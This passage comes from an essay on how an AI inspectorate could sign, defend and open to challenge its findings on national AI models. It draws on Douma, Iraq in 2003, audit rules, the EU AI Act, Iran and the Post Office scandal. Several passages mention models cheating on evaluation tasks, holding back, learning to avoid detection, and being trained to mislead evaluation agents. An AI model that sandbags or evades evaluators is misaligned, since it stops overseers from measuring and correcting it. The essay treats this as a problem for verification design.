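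Arias told member states that people in any thorough inquiry express "subjective views" and that he stood by the conclusion, according to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters*. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which came out of an inquiry into the leaks, argued that neither inspector had seen all the evidence. Henderson was not a member of the mission and lacked access to some of its material, including outside experts' assessments of the cylinders. Whelan left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis, and had confirmed in writing that he agreed with its interim report. The inquiry found that both had broken confidentiality rules, but it did not find that either had put Henderson's assessment online.

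These answers address the cylinders better than they address the toxicologists' view. Aaron Mate, who supports Whelan, quotes in *‘Highly Protected’* a legal filing in which the OPCW acknowledged that the published report did not include the toxicologists' information. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is critical of both inspectors, replies that the final report addressed most of the material from Whelan's draft. Both statements may be true, but readers of the final report still could not learn why the mission had set aside the toxicologists' view.

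A separate OPCW team later examined who was responsible and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people (OPCW, 2023). That is substantial evidence against the staging theory, although it comes from the same organisation. The team had a mandate to establish facts but no authority to make final findings of non-compliance (Syrians for Truth and Justice, *The 3rd Report of the OPCW Confirms the Governments Use of Chlorine*, 2023).

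Whelan challenged his punishment before the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies, and was awarded 20,000 euros. *Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, an Italian article in L'Antidiplomatico that is sympathetic to him, reports that the OPCW never formally told him the charges or gave him the full inquiry report. As Al-Bab points out, the ruling concerned the disciplinary procedure and not what happened in Douma, so the OPCW could still be right about the attack.

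An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this by recording disagreement before anyone signs. Whelan's written agreement to the interim report later counted against him, though he had raised concerns about the draft. A better form would let each reviewer agree with stated exceptions. For each exception, the dissenter would identify the disputed runs, the evidence they had and had not seen, and a test that could settle the matter. Someone would then calculate the result if the dissenter were right. If a reviewer believed that 30 of the 62 dismissed flags were real cheating, counting them that way would still leave State A's model at 51.2%. Counting 42 that way would lower the score to 50%, and the finding would depend on whether the reviewer was right.

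The official should answer each objection in writing by a deadline, because an inspector who can count on a proper answer has less reason to go to the press. Member states should receive the objection and the answer together. Whelan says he first wrote to Arias in March 2019 and received a reply in June that addressed none of his concerns but reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

State A's allies would quote any dissent they were given. They would probably also quote a leaked one, without the inspectorate's answer beside it. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister cited traces of a chemical in a confidential laboratory report to cast doubt on the OPCW's account of the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain. According to Al-Bab, the traces came from a control sample, but the OPCW did not explain this until some days later.

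### The partner who signs an audit

Company auditors already sign for work that AI tools have partly done. In Britain a named partner signs the audit report on the firm's behalf. In the United States the firm signs and has to name the partner in a public filing.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, published guidance on 30 March 2026 about AI tools that generate text or act as agents. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator in the world. The FRC says that the firm and the partner "retain full responsibility for audit quality". ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reports that British accountancy bodies have since repeated that AI tools do not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility.

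The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says reviewers need enough competence to spot a tool's likely mistakes, and may have to form their own view of part of the material and compare it with the output. It also says people should step in at set points while an agent is working, for example before it takes certain actions.

The FRC also warns that people can misuse a correct output. In its example, an auditor mistakes a tool's summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a full summary of the contracts, and overlooks other obligations. An official could make a similar mistake with State A by reading "no flag" as "no cheating". The FRC notes that AI can check every item instead of a sample, but its result on each item may be less conclusive. Evaluation agents that score all 1,000 runs have the same weakness.

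The FRC's guidance is less helpful on how much review is enough. It lets firms review less if a tool has done well in tests and their staff know how to use it, but leaves the acceptable number of errors to professional judgment. So a partner is accountable for the result but has no figure to show that the checking was adequate. An inspectorate could give its official such a figure by measuring how many errors its agents and reviewers together miss on staged runs.

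Another advantage of auditing is that a regulator can inspect a partner's files and punish poor work. An AI inspectorate would have no regulator above it unless its member states created one. But the audited company pays the partner's firm, a conflict of interest that an inspectorate funded by all its members would largely avoid.

### Findings of compliance

Audit partners sign favourable reports as well as critical ones, and may decline to give an opinion if they could not get enough evidence. An inspectorate also has good reason to require a signature on findings of compliance, since a state it has wrongly cleared will not complain. The official who signs may be the last person with both the information and a duty to look for the mistake.

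But the official would need to check different things. Suppose State B's model succeeds in 480 runs and fails in 520. Another 21 successes would put it above the line, so the finding would be wrong if faulty tasks or agents that gave up early had caused about 4% of the failures. Reviewers would have to read about 75 randomly chosen failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these. The official should also ask how hard the agents tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model showed signs of holding back.

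If its error rate held, the software would wrongly flag about 55 of 480 honest successes, so a file with no flags would suggest that it had stopped working. Similarly, METR would become more worried if future models showed far fewer instances of bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outside testers cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

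An official who has to sign every finding may stop reading them, since most inspections would probably end in compliance and the official could be signing 18 favourable findings a year. The IAEA issues one yearly report covering all of the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements in force. An inspectorate could choose two of the 18 findings at random and have a second official repeat the whole check, without telling the first official which two.

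Favourable findings should also be narrow. The official could sign a statement that the inspectorate found no indication that the declared model exceeded 50% on the agreed tasks, but not a statement that State B complies with the treaty, because the agents tested one model and State B may have others. The finding should lapse when State B changes the model.

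## Defending findings before the Security Council: Iraq, 2002-2003

Once an official signs a finding, governments that dislike it will attack it. UN inspectors faced this in early 2003, when they reported on Iraq to a Security Council whose most powerful member, the United States, had already decided that Iraq was hiding weapons.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors destroyed large quantities of these weapons, but they left in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. In November 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, in the words of a United Nations summary. UNMOVIC, a UN inspectorate under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. A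 team from the IAEA, whose Director General was then Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons.

By the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a UN press release that Scoop (2003) reposted. The IAEA had a much smaller team, averaging 14 inspectors and other experts. They made 237 inspections at about 148 locations before they had to leave in March, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

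On 5 February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, spent 90 minutes presenting American intelligence to the Council. "Every statement I make today is backed up by sources," he said (UN Security Council (2003), *4701st meeting*). Iraq's representative had seven minutes to answer, as Iraq's foreign minister complained in a written reply forwarded by its ambassador (Aldouri (2003), *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*). The Council's president invited members to put their questions to Blix and ElBaradei at a lunch afterwards. The inspectors answered publicly in their own statements on 14 February and 7 March.

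### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried and failed to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. The American government suspected they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Powell cited the tubes as evidence that Iraq had never abandoned its nuclear weapons programme (PBS, 2003), and President Bush had made the claim in two major speeches (Democracy Now!, 2003). Iraq said it wanted the tubes to copy a conventional rocket.

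By 27 January ElBaradei's IAEA inspectors had visited the sites where Iraq made and stored the rockets, taken samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read the contracts. In his statement to the Council that day, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said the tubes appeared to fit Iraq's explanation and would not suit centrifuges unless modified. He also said the attempt to buy them was prohibited, whatever they were for.

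On 14 February he was more guarded. The Agency had confirmed that Iraq made such rockets, but it was still exploring whether the tubes were for centrifuges. In his statement that day, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), he explained that Iraq had asked its suppliers for tight tolerances, meaning that the tubes could deviate very little from the specified dimensions. It was not obvious why an unguided rocket needed such precision, and the Agency had asked Iraq to explain.

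Iraq supplied design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples, and the Agency brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture. They learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, the project stalled for long periods, and each committee that investigated changed the specification. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes were "not likely to have been related to the manufacture of centrifuges", according to the Agency's published update to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed for centrifuges, and that the Agency would keep investigating.

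Many of these papers came from Iraq, which had an obvious interest in making the tubes' history look harmless. The inspectors had some protection against invented records, because they had seen the rockets and taken samples of the tubes themselves. The second half of their conclusion depended much less on Iraq's honesty, since specialists could judge how hard it would be to build a centrifuge from such tubes.

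The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the rocket programme was the best explanation for the tubes.

### The Niger documents

The British government said in September 2002 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and President Bush repeated the claim to Congress in January 2003. Several states also gave the IAEA documents that pointed to an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001.

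On 27 January ElBaradei could say only that he did not have enough information and wanted more. By 14 February he had received some. The inspectors then questioned both governments, which denied any sale. Iraq suggested that the reports had started with a visit by one of its officials to several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999.

A suspect's denial is weak evidence, but the Agency could test the documents without relying on Iraq. It compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the alleged sale documents with those of letters from various bodies of Niger's government. It concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were "not authentic", and ElBaradei told the Council so on 7 March. The Agency's April report called them forged. An American official said of them, "We fell for it," according to Democracy Now!

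ElBaradei dismissed only "these specific allegations" because, as the April report explained, a forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. In 2004 a British inquiry under Lord Butler concluded that the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa rested on other intelligence and had been well-founded. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Whether Iraq ever made an approach is therefore still open to argument, but because the inspectors had limited their conclusion to the documents, it survived both inquiries.

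### The trucks at Taji

Powell showed satellite images of an ammunition depot at Taji with 15 bunkers, four of which he said held chemical weapons. He said the first image contained "sure signs" of this, which included a building for special guards and leak-monitoring equipment and a truck he called a decontamination vehicle. In the second image, from 22 December, the truck was gone and UN inspectors' vehicles were arriving. Powell said this raised the "worrisome suspicion" that somebody had warned Iraq of the visit. He had some reason to suspect the depot, because Iraq had recently reported finding four chemical rockets there.

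Powell also told the Council that such images were hard for the average person, and for him, to interpret. He was passing on specialists' judgment that he could not check himself, much as an official might pass on an agent's score.

Nine days later, in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) discussed only one example from Powell's speech, the trucks at Taji, because it was the one case UNMOVIC was familiar with. Taji was a declared site that Iraq would have expected the inspectors to visit, and the two images were taken several weeks apart. He said the reported movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity" as the removal of banned weapons. He also said his inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any inspection in advance.

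Taken literally, "just as easily" means that the two images were equally likely under either explanation, so a government that had put the chance of chemical weapons at Taji at 70% before seeing them should still have put it at 70% afterwards. If an ordinary service truck stopped at the bunkers on half of all days, a pair of images taken weeks apart would show it in the first and not in the second a quarter of the time. Powell did not tell the Council how often such trucks visited bunkers that held only ordinary ammunition.

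Blix did not say that the bunkers had been free of chemical weapons, and he had no test that could show what they had held weeks before his inspectors arrived. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical weapons in Iraq. That is strong evidence against Powell's reading, but it does not establish what the truck was.

Iraq's written reply quoted Blix's sentence only up to "routine activity", leaving out the half about banned weapons. It also quoted him as saying that access was "always" prompt, when he had said "almost always". Powell had quoted ElBaradei just as selectively on 5 February. He repeated ElBaradei's remark that Iraq's December declaration contained no new information on some old questions, but left out his statements that the declaration was consistent with what the Agency already knew and that the old questions were not unresolved disarmament issues.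 Iraq's reply rightly complained about this omission.

### Where the inspectors would not clear Iraq

On chemical and biological weapons, the inspectors' reports were much less favourable to Iraq. Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991 without outsiders present, and it could produce little proof. In Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, the main gaps were these:

| Item | Iraq's account | Conflicting evidence | Blix's wording |
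|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | 19,500 used between 1983 and 1988 | An Iraqi air force document that gave 13,000 | "unaccounted for" |
| VX, a nerve agent | A few tonnes of poor quality, never put into weapons | Signs of higher purity and of use in weapons | "questions to be answered" |
| Anthrax | About 8,500 litres, all destroyed | Strong indications that Iraq made more and kept some | "It might still exist" |
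| Material for growing bacteria | All imports declared | Some 650 kg missing from the December declaration | "This is not evidence" |

The 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. An inspector had found the air force document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq handed it over four years later. The 650 kg of growth material would have been enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The table that listed it was missing from a document Iraq had resubmitted, and Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because the pages had been renumbered.

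Iraqi officials argued that they should have the benefit of the doubt if there was no evidence against them. Blix answered that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he said. He then suggested that Iraq might look for proof in sources such as budget requests, letters of credit and the testimony of people who had worked on the programmes.

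American officials used the January statement to support their case, RFE/RL (2003) reported the next day. On 14 February Blix was more explicit about what "unaccounted for" meant. He said of the 1,000 tonnes that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", although that remained possible. By then the phrase had been circulating for over two weeks. An inspectorate that reports "41 runs unresolved" should expect some governments to read it as 41 proven cases of cheating and others as 41 false alarms, so it should explain what "unresolved" means next to the number when it first reports it.

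Blix also made one clear finding against Iraq. In January he had said that two missiles might well be banned, because Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 to 183 kilometres and the Al Fatah to 161. UNMOVIC's experts then met specialists from several member states, who agreed unanimously that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the 150-kilometre limit. On 14 February Blix declared it prohibited. He did not rule on the Al Fatah, because the experts needed clearer data from Iraq.

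### The American and British case

Powell argued that the Council had placed the burden on Iraq to disarm and prove it. "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives," he said. Iraq had a long record of concealment, and nobody could search the house of every official and scientist. If Iraq was good at hiding weapons, the inspectors' failure to find any meant little, and more months of inspections would not settle the matter.

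Blix agreed with a good part of this. He said that Iraq had to provide the missing evidence and that finding it was not the inspectors' task. He contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and spent two years helping the IAEA confirm it. Some questions may also have been impossible for any inspection to answer. Iraq proposed technical methods for measuring the anthrax and VX ingredients it said it had destroyed, but Blix's experts were not very hopeful about assessing quantities poured into the ground years before. The IAEA had the same problem with 32 tonnes of a powerful explosive, HMX, which Iraq said it had mostly used for quarrying. The inspectors followed the paper trail and found traces of HMX where Iraq said it had stored the material, but no technical method could confirm how much had been exploded.

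The argument is flawed if concealment can explain every result. Powell treated a truck at a bunker as a sign of chemical weapons and its absence as a sign that Iraq had removed them. On that reasoning, no visit to Taji could have counted in Iraq's favour. Iraq objected that it was being asked to prove a negative. ElBaradei answered that, with intrusive inspections, the Agency could assess whether a country had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. The Agency estimated that it needed two to three more months to give credible assurance. Some uncertainty would remain, so it planned to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards.

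The inspectors did not get the extra months they had sought. The IAEA and UNMOVIC withdrew their staff after a warning of military action, and the last of them flew to Cyprus on 18 March. The invasion began on 19 March. Blix presented UNMOVIC's programme of future work to the Council the same day, as he recalled a month later in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). The Council took no decision on the programme.

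The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report was damaging to the American and British governments. The group found no chemical or biological weapons apart from a small number of old chemical shells, and no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, as Iraq had claimed. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, which gives some support to those who distrusted his intentions. The group could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agent, so some questions that Blix had left open remained unresolved even with the full access that came with occupation.

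ElBaradei's main nuclear judgments therefore held up, but UNMOVIC never reached an overall judgment on chemical and biological weapons that later events could confirm. The episode does not prove that inspectors will usually get such questions right. They worked under unusually favourable conditions, with a unanimous resolution behind them and an army gathering on the border. ElBaradei thought that this pressure had possibly improved Iraq's cooperation in the final weeks. The inspectors also depended on outside help. Blix recalled that in 1991 information from one government had helped inspectors uncover important parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Nobody can know whether a better defence of the findings would have delayed the war, since the governments that launched it did not accept that inspection could decide the question.

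### Checks an AI agent could have made

In 2003 the inspectors were short of time. They copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from Iraqi trading companies and government procurement departments, and the IAEA was still analysing this material when it wrote its April report. An AI agent could have sorted the contracts and marked every mention of tubes, magnets or carbon fibre within days.

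It could also have checked Powell's documents against each other. He played the Council a recording of two Iraqi officers. In the English translation on the screen, one tells the other that headquarters had sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". Powell read the passage back to the Council as an order "to clear out all of the areas", and added "Make sure there is nothing there". Both versions are in the UN's official record of the meeting. A program that compared the two texts would have marked the difference at once. It could just as easily have tested Iraq's complaint that a British paper Powell had praised copied a student's thesis.

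An agent could have compared the signatures and letterheads on the Niger documents with genuine examples, once someone had obtained them. For Taji, it could have gone through every available image of Iraq's 65 or so ammunition depots and counted how often the same kind of truck stood beside bunkers that nobody suspected. That would have been more valuable than studying two pictures more closely. A high count would have supported Blix's answer, and a low one would have been a reason to doubt it.

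An agent might equally have repeated the analysts' mistake. If it had learned from images that specialists had labelled "decontamination vehicle", it would have applied the label to similar trucks. An official who had not heard that Powell found the pictures hard to interpret might then have taken the agent's agreement with the analysts for independent confirmation.

### Work that needed a person

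Software could not have persuaded frightened witnesses to talk. When UNMOVIC first asked 11 Iraqis for private interviews, all refused to speak without an official present. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places of its choosing, and at first they too wanted an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to be seen alone but insisted on taping the conversation, and eventually two agreed to speak without a tape. The inspectors won these concessions by repeating their requests and pressing the government. They also settled how to interview Iraqis abroad and what guarantees of asylum to offer, but they had to leave before holding any such interview.

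Blix and ElBaradei had to explain their methods to people who wanted a different answer. ElBaradei's account of the tubes could persuade a sceptic because it explained the tight tolerances, the sceptic's best point, with a history that others could check. If he had only said that experts had found the tubes harmless, the Council would have had to choose between his experts and Powell's. Both men also changed their positions in public as evidence came in. ElBaradei became more doubtful about the tubes in February and less so in March, while Blix went from suspecting the Al Samoud 2 to banning it. They could do this without embarrassment because they had said at each stage which questions were still open.

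The hardest part was probably disputing a powerful government's interpretation only nine days after its Secretary of State's speech. Blix was polite about it, saying that his reservation did not detract from his "appreciation of the briefing", and he also rejected Iraq's interpretation in the same weeks. An agent could have written the sentence about routine activity. But a government can dismiss a program's output by questioning its settings or its maker, whereas Blix had a mandate from the Council and would have to face its members again at the next meeting.

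Blix also followed a rule that inspectors must report only on evidence they can examine themselves and "present publicly". An AI inspectorate would find this rule hard to follow. ElBaradei could describe in open session how Iraqi engineers had measured a few rockets. If another government challenged the finding on State A's model, the official could not read out the run records, because they contain State A's secrets. The official could still describe the tests, such as the one that put a false answer in a suspicious file, but the other governments would have to trust the official about the rest. Only State A, which can see the records, could say whether the description was fair.

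## What an accused state can demand

State A can check what the official tells other governments about its model against the run records, but this helps little unless it also has a right to answer. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons give accused states some such rights, and the European Union has recently given some to the developers of AI models.

### Rights in the nuclear and chemical treaties

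States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement based on a model text, which the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 90 of the model, the IAEA tells the state the results of its inspections and its conclusions. Paragraph 21 lets the state ask the Board of Governors to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement, and the Board must invite the state to take part in the discussion.

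Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. In doing so, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. The paragraph sets no fixed period for this, and the Board decides what is reasonable.

Under paragraph 22, a dispute can go to arbitration unless it is about a finding under paragraph 19 or an action the Board takes because of that finding. A state could go to arbitration over whether inspectors may enter a particular building, but not over whether the Board was right to accuse it. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If any appointment takes more than 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both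 sides.

One reason for this exclusion is that arbitration can take a year or more, and a state that had diverted material might need less time to make a weapon. Another is that the Board has to weigh many kinds of evidence, which governments may not want to leave to three arbitrators. Both reasons are weaker in State A's case. State A could put the extra safeguards on its model while the arbitrators worked, and three arbitrators with technical help could decide whether particular runs succeeded. A treaty could let them rule on the count and leave the consequences to the member states.

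The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state see the inspectors' findings before the final report. Under its verification annex, inspectors meet the state's representatives within 24 hours of finishing to go through their preliminary findings. They hand these over in writing, with a list of the samples and data they are taking away. The state may keep part of each sample. The inspectors write their final report within ten days and send it to the state, whose written comments go into an annex to the report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations.

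A stricter procedure, the challenge inspection, applies when one state formally accuses another. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can propose changes, but OPCW staff decide whether to accept them. No state is known to have asked for such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work under pressure.

An AI inspectorate could follow the rule on samples more easily than chemists can, because a copy of a run record is identical to the original, while two halves of a soil sample may differ.

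### Model developers under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and fine their developers. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Full enforcement was due to start in August 2026 for new models and a year later for those on sale before August 2025. The accused is a company, not a state, but this is the closest existing procedure to the one State A would face.

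Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer names in advance may see the rest of the file without deletions, and they may not tell the developer what it contains. The developer can also object that an expert who tested its model for the Commission was not independent.

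The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It leaves some gaps that would matter to State A. It gives the developer no right to have a test repeated. The right to see the file excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the text does not specify whether an evaluator's notes or logs are internal.

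The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' access. This is reasonable because a developer who could read the log would learn the tests. But the developer would then have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's, and could not tell, for example, if half the failures came from a broken connection.

### Iran, June 2025 to September 2026

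Procedural rights did little to settle the IAEA's latest dispute with Iran. It grew out of the unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared places, which UN News names as Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month.

Shafaq News reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused the Agency of a "biased report" that led to the resolution, which he said Israel then used as a "final pretext" for war. Iran International's *Iran says Grossi's remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack* (2025) reports that he said in October that Grossi's statements had "paved the way" for the attack. The order of events is not disputed, but the claim about cause is Iran's. Israel could hardly have prepared such a campaign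 in a day, so the resolution is unlikely to have caused it, although it may have made the attack easier to justify.

After the attack began, Grossi told CNN that the Agency had seen no evidence of a systematic effort by Iran to move to a nuclear weapon. This did not contradict his June statement to the Board, in which he had only declined to give an assurance. Baghaei still called the remark a "belated admission". An inspectorate could leave less room for this complaint by stating what it has not established on the same page as the finding.

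Some of the Agency's critics blamed its software. The Ron Paul Institute, an American group that opposes foreign military intervention, wrote that data from "Mosaic", a platform it attributed to the American company Palantir, had shaped the Agency's report of 31 May 2025. It said the platform inferred hostile intent from indirect signs, and repeated Iran's claim that leaked documents showed Grossi sharing the platform's output with Israel. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025) quoted a Bloomberg article that put a Palantir tool at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC and mentioned concern that the Agency might stray into intelligence work.

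These accounts combine a press report with two allegations. MOSAIC is the Agency's name for an overhaul of its safeguards software, finished in 2018, that produced more than 20 applications. Bloomberg reported that a Palantir tool was part of it. The claim that the tool's output decided the May report's conclusions is an allegation, as is the claim of sharing with Israel. Grossi based what he told the Board about the three places on particles that inspectors had collected by hand and on Iran's failure to explain them.

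In New York in October 2025, Grossi denied the main allegation. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025) is a summary that an AI system wrote from a recording, so his exact words are uncertain. According to the summary, he rejected the idea that the Agency blindly follows an AI platform's conclusions, and said that the Agency's inspectors draw the conclusions. He said that AI tools help to filter and order sources such as scientific publications and industrial data.

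This answers the charge that software decides, but a state could make the subtler charge that a filter affects which documents analysts read and which places inspectors ask to visit. The particles were in the samples whatever led the inspectors there, but a filter tuned to find evidence against Iran might have hidden evidence in its favour. Iran had no right under its agreement to find out how the filter worked, and Grossi could offer only his word. State A would have a stronger complaint, because evaluation agents would produce the evidence as well as sort it.

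After the attacks, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the Agency, as UN News' *Iran* reported. Iran later allowed visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor but kept inspectors out of the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

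The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, when the Board passed a further resolution on access. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates it to 12 June 2025, a day before the bombing, and says the finding concerned the uranium traces.

In Iran's reply, Baghaei said that the country had not been non-compliant and that what the Board called non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain a finding that came before them.

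Iran has a better argument about access. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that granting safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Grossi replied, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), that his inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout the war there. His reply addresses the danger of further attacks but not the condition of the damaged halls, which inspectors can judge only by visiting.

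The Agency's statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, yet the Board put off reporting Iran three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Iran therefore had almost 15 months between the finding and the referral because the Board chose to delay, not because any rule gave it that time. The referral may change little, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

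### A statistical flag that an athlete can answer

Anti-doping bodies have long dealt with accusations that begin with a calculation. The Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, records an athlete's blood values over several years. Software compares each new test with the athlete's earlier ones and flags a value that natural variation would produce less than about 1% of the time. It would flag about 100 of 10,000 clean passports, so a flag cannot count as proof.

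A flag goes to an expert who does not know the athlete's name. If this expert thinks doping is likely, two more experts look at the passport, and the case continues only if all three agree that doping is highly likely and any other cause highly unlikely. The athlete then receives the file and can offer an explanation, such as illness or training at altitude. The same experts review the explanation, and if they remain unanimous, the athlete faces a charge and a hearing, with a possible appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

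An accused athlete's answer sometimes succeeds. In June 2015, cycling's governing body and the World Anti-Doping Agency dropped their passport case against the Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger after receiving new information, days before the appeal hearing. But in 2009, shortly before the passport rules took effect, the skating union banned the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein for two years over her blood values. Doctors later diagnosed an inherited blood condition that could explain them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that the sports tribunal had violated her right to a fair hearing by refusing to hear her case in public.

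An inspectorate could send disputed runs, without the state's name, to reviewers who were not on the visit. This would work less well than it does for blood values, because only a few states have such models and an expert might recognise a model from how it answers. State A would also have to let its logs leave the inspection site.

The unanimity rule used in sport would be harder for an inspectorate to adopt. If three experts each recognise a real case nine times in ten, and judge independently, all three will recognise only 73% of real cases. Sports bodies accept this because they care more about not punishing a clean athlete than about catching every guilty one. For an inspectorate, missing a violation may be as serious as making a false accusation.

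### The Post Office and the rule that the computer is right

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

Section 69 of a 1984 Act required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before a court would accept what it printed. When the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, "the Post Office got its way", according to the Law Gazette. Since 2000 judges have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A minister's foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*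 (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not.

In principle, a defendant can overcome the presumption that software worked by showing that it may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But a subpostmaster whose screen showed a shortfall had no access to the system to find the fault. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the Ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and doubts that a different presumption would have prevented them. That is only partly convincing, because a prosecutor who has to prove that a program works must examine its fault records, and the presumption removes that need.

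The presumption was still in place after Parliament's latest debate on it. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March she offered a milder clause, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody could reasonably challenge it or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the clause on 10 March, after another peer had understood the minister to prefer changing the courts' procedural rules. The bill became law on 8 May, according to the UK Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the debate that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

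Two other speeches in the March debate are relevant to an inspectorate. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a faulty output "without having proper access to the system" that produced it. Lord Beamish said that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending the Horizon cases and was now opposing the first appeal over an earlier program, Capture (both speeches are on Parallel Parliament). An inspectorate that had relied on its agents to accuse states would have a similar reason to keep defending those agents, so someone outside the inspection team should decide disputes about how the agents performed.

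### A minimum list for State A

State A is better off than a subpostmaster because it has the model and engineers who understand it, but it lacks access to the agents that scored the model. The count after the review is 542 successes, so State A can escape the finding only by discrediting 42 of them.

The following list assumes that State A receives a draft before the official signs. The limits and times are proposals.

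| State A can demand | What it could learn about the tests | Time needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run records | The 100 scored tasks | None, if copies are ready | The 400 practice tasks stay sealed |
| The agents' version and instructions | How to train a model to mislead them | Up to 5 days | Only an outside expert reads them |
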